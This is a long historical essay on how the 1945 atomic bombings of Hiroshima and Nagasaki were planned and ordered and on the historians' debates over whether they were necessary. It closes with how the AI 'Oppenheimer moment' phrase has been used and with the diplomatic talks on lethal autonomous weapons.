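# Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the AI "Oppenheimer moment"

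## The bombings of August 1945 and how they were ordered

Since 2023 film-makers, ministers and AI developers have said that artificial intelligence faces an "Oppenheimer moment", after J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. They cite 1945 because scientists and officials then took a new kind of weapon from its first test to its first use in three weeks, and people have argued ever since about whether anyone could have prevented its use and who should be held responsible.

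The United States dropped one atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki on 9 August, and Japan surrendered within a week. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The Manhattan Project, a secret US wartime programme with British and Canadian participation, built the bombs. General Leslie Groves directed it from 1942. The project's original rival was Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. Physicists who had fled Hitler feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Secretary of War Henry Stimson recalled in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (1947) that the common aim throughout the war was "to be the first to produce an atomic weapon and use it". Germany never came close to building one and surrendered in May 1945, before the Americans had a bomb to test.

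Groves wrote in an April 1945 memorandum that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan", according to *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified American and Japanese documents.

Groves wrote that memorandum for a new president, Harry Truman, who had been vice-president for less than three months when Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April. Truman learned the full scope of the project only on 25 April, when Stimson and Groves briefed him. Groves brought 23 pages on the science, the factories, the money and the plans for use. In his own three pages, Stimson warned that the American monopoly would not last and that the weapon might one day destroy modern civilization. The meeting took no more than 45 minutes. The historian Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, finds it hard to imagine anyone absorbing so much in that time, and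 Groves later recalled Truman complaining that he did not like to read papers.

### Choosing the cities

Two days after the briefing, air force officers and Manhattan Project scientists held the first meeting of the Target Committee, which was to recommend which Japanese cities to bomb. The committee met again on 10 and 11 May in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that was designing the bombs. According to the summary of that meeting (Target Committee, 1945), a target should be important and lie in an urban area more than three miles across, be easy to damage effectively by blast, and be unlikely to be hit by other American bombers before August. Tokyo did badly on the last condition because air raids had already burned most of it.

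The committee put Kyoto and Hiroshima at the top of its list, followed by Yokohama and the arsenal at Kokura. Kyoto had a million people, and the members reasoned that because it was an intellectual centre, its inhabitants would better understand the weapon that had hit them. Hiroshima was an army depot and port, and the nearby hills might focus the blast. The members also agreed that any small military objective should be inside a much larger area vulnerable to blast, in case the bomb missed.

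At its third meeting, on 28 May, the committee chose Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata as targets. According to the minutes, quoted in *Four Days in May* (Malloy 2009), it left the choice of aiming points to the base in the Pacific. It also decided to disregard the location of industrial areas, which were small and scattered around the edges of these cities, and to try to place the first bomb in the city centre.

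Stimson had not seen any of this. He disliked the bombing of civilians, and on 29 May he discussed it with General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff. Marshall suggested using the bomb first on a purely military target, such as a large naval installation, and then on manufacturing areas after warning the people there to leave. The next morning Stimson summoned Groves and demanded the target list. Groves tried to put him off, saying he would rather show it to Marshall first. According to Groves's later account, Stimson replied that he was "the kingpin" on this matter. Stimson struck out Kyoto, which he had visited in the 1920s, because it was Japan's old capital and a centre of its culture. Groves's note to the air force that day said that Stimson and Marshall had not approved the three targets, "particularly Kyoto". Malloy suspects from this wording that they objected to more than one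 city, though any wider objection did not last beyond the following afternoon.

On 31 May the Interim Committee met at the Pentagon. This mostly civilian group under Stimson advised on the bomb's use and on postwar control of atomic energy. Its members included the science administrators Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton, and James Byrnes, who represented Truman and soon became Secretary of State. The physicists Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised it as the Scientific Panel. Marshall attended but left at lunch, so he missed the discussion of targets.

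Over lunch the group considered a harmless demonstration to persuade Japan to surrender. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* lists the objections: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and the shock of surprise would be lost. In the afternoon Stimson said that they could not concentrate on a civilian area, but that the bomb should make a deep psychological impression on as many inhabitants as possible. It is hard to see how one bomb could do both, but Conant suggested a target that seemed to meet both aims, a vital war plant with a large workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". The committee accepted his suggestion and agreed to give no warning.

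The Interim Committee made the recommendation formal on 1 June. According to the minutes, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), the final selection of the target was "essentially a military decision", which left the military to choose the city and the point within it. Groves attended the 31 May meeting and had the Target Committee's decision, made three days earlier, to ignore the industrial areas. Malloy finds no sign that he mentioned it, then or later.

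Stimson took the recommendation to Truman on 6 June. He also complained about the fire raids on Japanese cities. According to his diary, he did not want the United States to get a reputation for "outdoing Hitler in atrocities", and he feared that the air force would bomb Japan so thoroughly that the new weapon would have no fair background to show its strength. He recorded that Truman laughed and said he understood. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its advice, after the Scientific Panel had rejected a plea from scientists in Chicago to demonstrate the bomb first.

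### The test, the order and the ultimatum

Los Alamos had two designs. The uranium bomb, "Little Boy", worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another, and its makers were confident enough to use it untested. The plutonium bomb, "Fat Man", used a shell of conventional explosive to crush a ball of plutonium. They were not sure this would work, so they tested it, under the name Trinity, near Alamogordo, New Mexico, at 5:30 a.m. on 16 July. Groves estimated that the explosion, from about 13½ pounds of plutonium, was equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT.

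Truman was then at Potsdam, outside Berlin, meeting Stalin and Churchill. Groves's full report reached him on 21 July, and on the 24th Stimson showed him a schedule. The first bomb "of tested type" would be ready about 6 August, the second about 24 August, perhaps three more in September, and seven or more in December. The uranium bomb was not on this list because nobody had tested its type. Two bombs would therefore be ready in early August, but Wellerstein points out that it is unclear whether Truman understood this.

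Stimson used the same conversation to make sure Kyoto stayed off the target list. He argued that destroying it would leave the Japanese so bitter that they might side with the Russians after the war, and Truman agreed emphatically.

The air force commanders wanted a written order before they destroyed a city with a single bomb. Groves drafted one in Washington, and Stimson and Marshall approved it at Potsdam. General Thomas Handy, acting for Marshall, signed it on 25 July and addressed it to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces in the Pacific. Handy (1945), in *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*, directed the 509th Composite Group, which had trained for the task, to drop its first "special bomb" on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon after about 3 August as the weather allowed the crew to see the target. Nagasaki was a very late addition, since a draft of 24 July,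 posted by the National Security Archive, names only the other three cities.

The order's second paragraph, the most important for what followed, told Spaatz's crews to deliver further bombs on the same cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff". They needed no further approval from Washington. The pace would depend on production and weather, and the order set no limit on the number of bombs. Malloy judges that Truman almost certainly discussed the order beforehand. Truman did not sign it or any other order to use the bomb.

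On 26 July, a day after Handy signed, the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration. It demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if Japan refused. It did not mention an atomic bomb or say whether Japan could keep its emperor, although Stimson had pressed for a promise that it could. Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki told reporters that his government would ignore the declaration, and the order to Spaatz remained in effect.

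### 6 to 15 August

Bad weather delayed the first mission for several days. On the morning of 6 August the B-29 *Enola Gay*, flying from the Pacific island of Tinian, dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima, and it exploded at 8:15. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's standard early account, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, the all-clear from an earlier alert had sounded 45 minutes before the explosion. Nearly all the city's schoolchildren were outdoors, helping to clear firebreaks. Fires broke out simultaneously across the flat city centre and merged into a firestorm that burned out 4.4 square miles. More than 90 percent of the city's doctors were killed or injured.

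Hiroshima held the headquarters of an army and one of Japan's largest military supply depots. But the crew had aimed at the city as a whole. The Interim Committee had recommended a war plant as the target, but the plan no longer specified one by the time it reached Tinian from the Pentagon. Hiroshima's big factories stood on the outskirts, and the Survey judged that plants responsible for nearly three-quarters of the city's industrial output could have been running normally within 30 days.

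On 8 August the Soviet Union declared war on Japan, as Stalin had promised his allies, and early the next day its troops invaded Japanese-held Manchuria. The declaration ended the Japanese government's hope that the Soviet Union would mediate a peace.

Later that morning, 9 August, a second B-29 carried the plutonium bomb to Kokura, was unable to attack the city, and went on to Nagasaki. No one in Washington had made a new decision, because the order of 25 July did not require one. The bomb exploded at 11:02, seven minutes before the air-raid signal. The city's tunnel shelters could hold about 30 percent of the population, but only about 400 people were in them. Hills confined the worst destruction to about 1.8 square miles in the Urakami valley. Large industrial plants stood along the valley, so Nagasaki fit the Interim Committee's description of a target more closely than Hiroshima did.

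Japan's leaders argued late into that night, and on 10 August they offered to accept the Potsdam terms provided that the emperor kept his prerogatives as sovereign. The same day Groves reported to Marshall that the next plutonium bomb would be ready to drop after 17 August, a week earlier than Truman's list had shown. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the memorandum that no one was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman, who had signed no order to begin the atomic bombings, told his cabinet that he had ordered them stopped. According to the diary of Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace, which Wellerstein considers reliable, Truman said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he did not like killing "all those kids".

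The halt was provisional, and on 13 August, with no answer yet from Tokyo, two American officers discussed by telephone whether to save the coming bombs to support an invasion. The American reply to Japan's surrender offer had neither accepted nor rejected its condition about the emperor, but placed him under the authority of the Allied commander. On 14 August Emperor Hirohito told his ministers to accept the American terms. That night army officers tried and failed to seize the palace and the recording of his surrender speech. The speech aired on 15 August, and Japanese representatives signed the surrender on 2 September.

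### Counting the dead

Published death tolls fall into two groups that differ by a factor of about two. Wellerstein (2020) traces the history of both in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* The low estimates, which go back to American military and government studies of the 1940s, give about 70,000 dead at Hiroshima and 40,000 at Nagasaki, or 110,000 together. The high estimates, which come from a recount that Japanese and international scientists published in 1977, give about 140,000 and 70,000, or 210,000 together. Almost all these figures count only deaths within several months of the bombings, so they leave out later cancers.

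Early investigators could not count bodies in a burned city, so they estimated the share of people who had died at each distance from the explosion. They relied heavily on school records, because schools knew where their pupils had been. They then multiplied each share by the number of people thought to have been at that distance. The British Mission to Japan estimated 37,000 deaths in Nagasaki this way, close to the 34,000 it drew from population records.

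The weak point is the number of people in Hiroshima, which the Survey put at about 245,000. That would mean roughly 30 percent died. Official records missed many others, including commuters and Korean forced labourers, whom the 1977 recount was meant to include. But counting them cannot explain the whole gap between the estimates. At a 30 percent death rate, 140,000 deaths would require about 467,000 people in a city whose wartime population peaked at 380,000, so the higher estimate also implies a higher death rate.

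Both groups of figures were produced with care. Stafford Warren, who led the Manhattan Project's own count, told Congress he was embarrassed to have nothing better than a guess. The scientists of the 1970s felt that undercounting the dead was an injustice in itself. Wellerstein sees no defensible reason to choose a number midway between the two, and recommends naming whoever produced the number one gives.

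Even the low figure for Hiroshima is about as large as the toll of the worst conventional raid of the war. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, some 300 B-29s dropped incendiary bombs on Tokyo and burned out nearly 16 square miles. The Survey estimated that the raid killed no more people than the Hiroshima bomb and injured fewer, although the bomb was dropped by a single aircraft and destroyed little more than a quarter as much area. The fire raids continued through the spring and summer, and according to the Department of Energy, the air force planned to eliminate every major Japanese city by 1 January 1946. Hiroshima was still intact in August because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had reserved it for the atomic bomb.

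## Why the bomb was used and whether it was needed: what historians dispute

People who argue about Hiroshima are often answering different questions. Some ask what American leaders hoped to achieve. Others ask whether Japan would have surrendered soon anyway, or why its leaders surrendered when they did. More recently, historians have also asked whether Truman made a decision at all. Answering one question doesn't settle the others. Truman could have wanted only to end the war quickly and still have used a weapon he did not need. The bomb could have caused the surrender in August even if Japan would have surrendered without it by October.

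The answers don't settle whether the bombing was right, either. Walker's 1990 survey of the scholarship, *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, describes two historians who illustrate this. Herbert Feis concluded in 1961 that the war would have ended by the close of 1945 without the bomb or an invasion, but he thought using the bomb was justified because officials believed it would save American lives. Lisle Rose denied in 1973 that Truman had bombed Hiroshima for political reasons, but still called the destruction of the two cities "vile acts". Wellerstein (2013), in *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, thinks motives are the wrong basis for a moral verdict and would rather ask when, if ever, it is justified to use weapons of mass destruction on civilians.

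### Stimson's defence

The traditionalist view is that the United States used the bomb to end the war quickly and was justified in doing so because the alternative was an invasion with heavy casualties. This view goes back to an article that Stimson published in February 1947 to answer growing public criticism. According to the History News Network, Conant suggested the article and McGeorge Bundy, the son of Stimson's assistant, wrote most of it.

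Stimson called the use of the bomb "our least abhorrent choice". In his account, Japan still had about five million troops in July 1945 and showed no sign of accepting unconditional surrender. American forces planned to invade Kyushu, the southernmost main island, on 1 November and the main island of Honshu the next spring. Stimson wrote that he had been told to expect "over a million casualties, to American forces alone". He believed that only a tremendous shock could make the emperor and his advisers give in. He admitted that fire raids up to November would have destroyed more than the few available atomic bombs, but he argued that the bomb worked as a psychological weapon because the Japanese could not know how few there were.

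The article contains some evidence against its own conclusion. Stimson wrote that the United States held two cards, the bomb and the emperor's authority over his troops, and he reprinted his advice of 2 July to let the dynasty continue. The Potsdam Declaration left that promise out, so the United States bombed Hiroshima without first trying to use the emperor's authority. According to Walker, Bundy conceded four decades later that the article had overstated how much officials considered other options.

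### The cost of an invasion

Truman reviewed the invasion plan with his military chiefs on 18 June, and they gave him no total for expected losses. *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House* (McFarland, 1945) records that Marshall read out a paper in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered it wrong to give a numerical estimate. They instead listed the killed, wounded and missing from recent campaigns. These were 31,000 on Luzon in the Philippines, 20,000 on Iwo Jima and nearly 42,000 on Okinawa. They expected casualties in the first 30 days on Kyushu to be no higher than on Luzon. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, expected a figure between those for Luzon and Okinawa.

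Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, pointed out that the troops on Okinawa had suffered 35 percent casualties and proposed applying that rate to Kyushu. Marshall put the Kyushu force at 766,700, which would mean about 268,000 casualties, though the minutes don't show anyone making that calculation. But Leahy wrote in his diary that Marshall expected at most 63,000 casualties among 190,000 combat troops. The two men were assuming similar casualty rates, and the totals differ mainly because of which troops are counted as exposed to the fighting.

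Later figures are even harder to compare, because some include all casualties and others only deaths. The figures in the table come from the minutes, Stimson, Walker's survey and the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Bibliography on the Debate over the Bomb*.

| Who gave the figure | American losses | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| King, June 1945 | about 31,000 to 42,000 casualties | Kyushu |
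| Stimson, 1947 | over 1,000,000 casualties | all operations, into late 1946 |
| Truman, after the war | 500,000 deaths | invasion of Japan |
| Rufus Miles, 1985 | at most 20,000 deaths | the wartime estimates Miles found |
| Barton Bernstein, 1986 | 46,000 deaths | the worst wartime projection Bernstein found |
| Richard Frank, 1999 | 33,000 to 39,000 deaths | Frank's own estimate |

D. M. Giangreco's *Hell to Pay* (2009) defends estimates in the hundreds of thousands, but most of the later work in the table points to tens of thousands of deaths.

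Walker thinks the size of the casualty estimates matters little to the question of motive. In an interview with Voices of the Manhattan Project (2016), he said that about 775 American soldiers and marines died in combat in July 1945, a month without a major battle, and over 2,000 more died from other causes. Another 880 sailors died after a submarine sank the cruiser *Indianapolis*. Walker imagines an adviser offering Truman the bomb as a way to save 40,000 American lives, then 10,000, then 1,000, then 100. He thinks Truman would have said yes each time. If so, Truman did not need the half-million figure in August 1945, and it became important only when he had to defend himself afterwards.

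### Alperovitz's case and the replies to it

Gar Alperovitz's *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) made the best-known revisionist case that the United States did not need the bomb to defeat Japan and used it largely to impress the Soviet Union. Earlier critics had suspected this, but Alperovitz could draw on newly opened papers. In *Hiroshima After Sixty Years*, Alperovitz (2005) calls the bombings unnecessary but describes the evidence that they were meant mainly to impress the Soviet Union as "strong, but not conclusive".

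Japan's navy was nearly gone and its cities were burning, and hardly anyone disputes that it had lost. Revisionists argue that it was also looking for a way out of the war. On 12 July Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo cabled Naotake Sato, his ambassador in Moscow, that Japan would have to fight on as long as the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender. American codebreakers read the message, and Truman's diary shows that he knew of it, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Hiroshima at 60* (2005), a summary of a later survey by Walker. It seems to follow that a promise to keep the emperor would have ended the war.

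Richard Frank's *Downfall* (1999) is the main reply. Frank used Japanese records opened after Emperor Hirohito's death in 1989, and Walker credits him with showing "beyond reasonable doubt" that before Hiroshima, Japan's government had not decided to surrender. The rest of the intercepted traffic supports Frank. Sato kept asking Togo what terms Japan would accept, and Togo couldn't tell him because the government had not agreed on any. The militants wanted to keep the emperor, avoid occupation of most of the country, disarm their own forces and hold their own war-crimes trials. Even Koichi Kido, the emperor's closest adviser and a member of the peace party, had hoped for a settlement without occupation, according to The National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable*. When Marshall asked his intelligence officer, John Weckerling, what one of Togo's messages meant, Weckerling thought it was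 most likely a ploy to exploit American war-weariness.

Japan's army also planned to kill so many Americans on the beaches that Washington would offer better terms. Marshall told Truman on 18 June to expect about 350,000 Japanese troops on Kyushu. Bernstein (2023) writes in *Interpreting Atomic Bomb History* that by early August, evidence of a much larger build-up had alarmed officials in Washington, and some considered landing elsewhere. Frank concludes that the United States would eventually have called the invasion off. The build-up weakens the revisionists' case, since a government sending that many troops to defend its beaches is not about to give up. Frank's conclusion also weakens Stimson's case, because without an invasion, the alternative to the bomb was more months of blockade and fire raids while the war went on in occupied Asia. Bernstein cites an estimate of about 100,000 deaths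 a week.

Alperovitz also argues that American leaders knew they could do without the bomb. He quotes officers, including Leahy, Dwight Eisenhower and the bomber commander Curtis LeMay, who said after the war that it had been unnecessary. Bernstein reviewed these cases and found no good evidence that any of the officers had opposed using the bomb until after Hiroshima. No record from 1945 supports Eisenhower's story that he told Stimson in person that he objected. LeMay was pressing for a third bomb in August. Many of the critics also had an interest in claiming that their own service had already won the war.

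The minutes of the 18 June meeting are better evidence for Alperovitz than these recollections. Leahy argued there that insisting on unconditional surrender would only make the Japanese desperate and raise American losses. In their paper, the Joint Chiefs suggested that Soviet entry into the war "may well be the decisive action levering them into capitulation", either at once or shortly after an American landing. Walker has said he never found anyone at the time claiming that a Soviet invasion would be enough by itself to make Japan surrender. The paper comes closer to that claim than he suggests, although its reference to a landing makes it ambiguous.

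Historians also dispute how far the bomb was meant to influence the Soviet Union. Byrnes told a scientist that it would make "the Russians more manageable in Europe", and Alperovitz argued in 1965 that Truman had put off the Potsdam meeting until the bomb was ready. Truman's papers, published in the 1980s, contain evidence for each side, and he does not seem to have had a settled forecast of how the war would end. After Stalin promised that the Soviet Union would enter the war in mid-August, Truman wrote "Fini Japs when that comes about". The next day he wrote that Japan would fold before the Russians came in, once the bomb appeared over its homeland, and told his wife that the war would now end a year sooner.

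Martin Sherwin and Bernstein both tested Alperovitz's thesis in 1975 and broadly agreed that officials used the bomb mainly to end the war but also hoped for diplomatic gains, which Bernstein called "a bonus". Most historians have stayed near that position. Revisionists still ask, with good reason, why Truman and Byrnes dropped the promise about the emperor from the Potsdam Declaration if Truman wanted the quickest possible peace. The usual answer is that they feared a public backlash. Alperovitz replies that leading Republicans were openly calling for clearer terms.

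### Whether Japan would have surrendered before November

Much of the disagreement here comes from the word "soon", which can mean before the invasion planned for 1 November or by mid-August.

Bernstein examined five alternatives to the bomb: waiting for the Soviet attack, demonstrating the weapon, softening the surrender terms, following up Japanese peace feelers, and relying on conventional bombing and blockade. He doubted that any one of them would have brought a prompt surrender. In the 1990s he thought it "very likely, though certainly not definite" that a combination would have ended the war before November. He rejected the revisionist claim that the war could have ended as early as it did, or earlier, without the bomb. The Japanese historian Sadao Asada is more doubtful, and thinks Japan might have held out past November if it had faced only the Soviet attack.

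Without the bomb, Japan would therefore probably have surrendered before the invasion, though this is far from certain, and a surrender by 15 August looks doubtful. But none of the alternatives was tested on its own, and Japan's leaders received two shocks within three days.

### The bomb, the Soviet attack and the meetings of 9 and 10 August

Stimson had no doubt that the atomic bomb was the controlling factor in Japan's surrender. Hasegawa (2007) argues in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion* that the Soviet declaration of war mattered more, though he says neither event was decisive on its own.

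His best evidence comes from 7 August, the day after Hiroshima. The cabinet met, the army played down the bomb, and ministers agreed to send investigators. Togo then cabled Sato, telling him to get an answer from Moscow at once. The government still hoped that Stalin would mediate, and the bomb had only made it more anxious to hear from him.

Asada and Frank emphasise the following day, when Hirohito told Togo that such a weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war and that he wanted to end it as soon as possible. Hasegawa points out that the emperor also spoke of bargaining for better conditions. Japan was then bargaining only with the Soviet government.

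News of the Soviet attack reached Tokyo at about four in the morning on 9 August. The Supreme War Council, the six men who directed the war, met a few hours later. Three would accept the Potsdam terms if the throne survived, while the other three held out for all four of the militants' conditions. News of the Nagasaki bombing arrived during the meeting and changed no one's position. The cabinet also deadlocked. That afternoon the diplomat Mamoru Shigemitsu warned Kido what a further Soviet advance would mean for the imperial house, and Kido then persuaded Hirohito to intervene. At the conference that produced the surrender offer of 10 August, Hirohito sided with those who asked for only one condition.

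Testimony from military leaders mostly supports Hasegawa. The army's deputy chief of staff, Torashiro Kawabe, wrote on 7 August that the reports from Hiroshima had seriously disturbed him. Two days later he wrote "The Soviets have finally risen!" and admitted that his judgment had been wrong. But both times he wanted to keep fighting, and when American interrogators asked him in 1949 which shock had mattered more, he could not say. Admiral Soemu Toyoda, the navy's chief of staff, told them the Soviet attack had mattered more. On 13 August Prime Minister Suzuki argued against delaying surrender, saying the Soviets would soon take Hokkaido, Japan's northern island.

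Hasegawa is convincing about the Japanese government's hopes for help from Moscow, but less so about the emperor. He concedes that it is hard to document how the Soviet attack affected Hirohito. He also treats the leaders' silence about the attack in their later discussions as proof that they were in denial, an interpretation that almost no evidence could contradict. The Council did not meet until after the attack, but Suzuki had asked for a meeting the night before, and some members had said they were busy. Hasegawa reasonably answers that men in real alarm would have made time.

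Frank has suggested that the bomb convinced the emperor to surrender and that the Soviet attack convinced the generals commanding Japan's armies in Asia, who might otherwise have ignored the emperor's order. Walker finds this persuasive, but Wellerstein doubts that anyone can separate the two effects. For at least one leader, Navy Minister Mitsumasa Yonai, both shocks were partly a pretext. On 12 August he called them a godsend because they let Japan stop fighting without admitting that its leaders feared unrest at home.

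Historians agree more about Nagasaki. Hasegawa thinks Japan would have decided to surrender without the second bomb, and even Asada, who thinks Hiroshima was the main cause of the surrender, considers Nagasaki unnecessary.

### Walker's middle ground and the "assumption of use"

Walker was the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission when he published his 1990 survey, which reported a consensus among scholars that "the bomb was not needed to avoid an invasion of Japan" or to end the war fairly soon. In the 2016 interview, he complained that scholars on the left had constantly quoted the article out of context, presenting him as a conservative official historian who agreed with them. "That really annoyed me", he said, and it was one reason he wrote a book on the subject, *Prompt and Utter Destruction*.

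He had a point. A few lines later, the survey says it is much harder to tell whether the bomb shortened the war and saved lives. It also reports a consensus that officials used the bomb primarily for military reasons and only secondarily for diplomatic ones. According to The Wilson Quarterly's summary, by 2005 Walker held that the bomb was probably not necessary to end the war before the invasion, but was necessary to end it at the earliest possible moment. Ending it then might have saved several thousand American lives, which he thought was ample reason for a president in Truman's place to use the bomb.

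Not all historians accept this middle-ground view. When Walker described it at a 2013 workshop and suggested that the debate had become less heated, the historian Peter Kuznik responded by defending the revisionist case.

The middle-ground view relies heavily on what Bernstein calls the "assumption of use". Roosevelt's officials built the bomb expecting to use it, and Truman inherited that expectation along with the project. No one had to argue for dropping it, because those in authority saw no reason not to. Bernstein's five alternatives are therefore largely a list made in hindsight. Officials touched on some of them but were not looking for a way to avoid using the bomb.

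Truman and his advisers added the bomb to the blockade, the fire raids and the landing plans, and hoped that together these would be enough to make Japan surrender. They did not think they were choosing between the bomb and an invasion. After Nagasaki, Marshall was considering atomic bombs as battlefield weapons for Kyushu. Bernstein writes that Truman and his advisers were surprised and unprepared when Japan offered to surrender on 10 August.

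Leon Sigal's *Fighting to a Finish* (1988) goes further, arguing that Groves and the military commanders made the important decisions and that in practice Truman could only stop them. Walker finds this useful but incomplete because it doesn't explain why the men at the top never took control.

### Whether Truman knew what he was approving

Wellerstein argues in *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) that Truman misunderstood what was about to happen. According to Ross's account of the argument in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, Truman left almost everything about the bomb to subordinates, and his one real intervention was to back Stimson in sparing Kyoto. Wellerstein believes that Stimson exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and Hiroshima to make his case, and that Truman came away thinking he had chosen a military target over a city full of civilians.

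The evidence is mostly Truman's own words and actions at the time. In his Potsdam diary he described the target as "purely military". He told the public that Hiroshima was "a military base", and Wellerstein thinks he probably believed it. Nagasaki may well have surprised him, given the schedule he had seen at Potsdam. On the morning of 10 August, before Truman told his cabinet that he had halted the bombing, Stimson showed him photographs of Hiroshima and guessed that 100,000 people had died. Wellerstein reads the halt mainly as a sign that Truman had understood for the first time what he had authorised, and less as a sign of regret.

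Bernstein had used some of the same evidence in the 1980s and concluded, less generously, that Truman was deceiving himself. It is difficult to choose between the two views. On 25 April Stimson took Truman through a memorandum describing a weapon "one bomb of which could destroy a whole city", and the Interim Committee's advice to Truman specified a target surrounded by workers' houses. He had been told enough to work out what would happen to Hiroshima. It is harder to know whether he did, because nobody recorded most of the conversations that might tell us.

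Reviewers have mostly accepted Wellerstein's account of 1945. Ross calls it the most original part of the book, but objects to the thinner treatment of 1945 to 1950 and to large claims about Truman's influence on later presidents. Lauder, in *The Burden of the Bomb*, finds the case about targets strong and approves of Wellerstein's preference for documents of the time over memoirs. He faults the book for omitting Warner Schilling's classic article on the hydrogen bomb, which describes how presidents decide without choosing. *Publishers Weekly*, quoted in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Reviews*, praised "a remarkable act of reading between the lines". Wellerstein's method does rely on such inference, which is the best reason for caution about his conclusions.

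## What an AI "Oppenheimer moment" means and whether deployment is irreversible

Many historians doubt that there was a single decision to drop the atomic bomb in 1945, and if there was one, it was not Oppenheimer's to make. People who say that AI faces an "Oppenheimer moment" assume that someone faced a choice then, so the phrase does not describe even Oppenheimer's situation well. They also disagree about who is choosing in the case of AI, and some use the phrase to recommend opposite courses of action.

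### Nolan, Karp and Schallenberg

The phrase spread in July 2023 with the release of Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer*, in a version where scientists are the ones who have to choose. Nolan said leading AI researchers were calling this their "Oppenheimer moment" and asking what scientists owe the world when they build something whose consequences they cannot foresee.

Nolan told Mecklin (2023), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he first heard of Oppenheimer as a teenager in England in the early 1980s, when everyone around him feared nuclear war. Years later he learned that the Los Alamos scientists could not completely rule out that the Trinity test would set the air on fire and kill everything alive, but ran it anyway. Nolan had already used the episode in his film *Tenet* to illustrate the danger of knowledge, because once something is known "you can't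 wind the clock back". He said that he doesn't make films to send a message, and that anyone claiming simple answers to Oppenheimer's story is ignoring parts of it.

In the same month, Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, published an essay in the *New York Times* titled "Our Oppenheimer Moment". Palantir sells data and targeting software to armed forces. Karp argued that American engineers should build AI weapons because the country's rivals would build them anyway. He worried that engineers would refuse, whereas Nolan's researchers worried that they had built something terrible. Palantir stood to profit if readers agreed with Karp, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but does not refute it.

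Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, made the best-known political use of the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" when he opened a conference on autonomous weapons systems in Vienna in April 2024. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. Schallenberg wanted governments to agree on rules before the weapons spread. *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* (2024), a report by the campaign alliance Stop Killer Robots, quotes him as saying, "We cannot let this moment pass without taking action". *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (Klare, 2024) quotes his warning that the "preventative window for such action is closing".

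### From Vienna to the Geneva talks

Austria (2024) counted over 1,000 participants, including delegates from 144 states, and called the conference the largest global gathering so far on autonomous weapons. The chair's summary repeated Schallenberg's phrase. As Digital Journal reported, the summary warned that geopolitical tensions could lead a scientific breakthrough "down a very dangerous path" and committed the group to work urgently for an international legal instrument. The summary was Austria's own text, neither a treaty nor a negotiated declaration. According to Article 36's *Vienna Conference*, Austria invited the states to associate themselves with the summary's key points.

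Almost everyone in Vienna agreed that humans must keep control over the use of force, but not on where to write the rules. For a decade, states had discussed the matter in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Russia and the United States had opposed binding rules there. Klare reports that most states at the conference, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan, wanted to negotiate a treaty, preferably through the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The United States, Britain, Japan and several others preferred to stay in Geneva.

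The General Assembly has passed resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons by large margins, although they aren't binding. The first passed in December 2023 with 152 votes in favour, and the second passed a year later with 166, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The third, in December 2025, got 164 votes in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, note that the United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi; China abstained.

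Support has held up since then. In November 2025, 156 states voted in favour in the Assembly's First Committee, which votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). The next autumn the figure was 163 (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

The opponents argue that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. American diplomats went further in 2025, when they voted against a related resolution on military AI in general. They said it risked leading to a global regime of "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

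A group of government experts in Geneva had until the end of 2026 to draft the elements of an instrument. Bruun and colleagues describe long arguments over definitions, which would determine which weapons the rules covered. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal", while most states feared it would exempt weapons that only injure people or destroy property. States also disagreed about whether the law already requires human control. Austria and Pakistan thought it did. The United States considered control a useful way to comply with the law but not a legal requirement in itself.

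In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's review conference was to decide in November whether to start negotiating a treaty.

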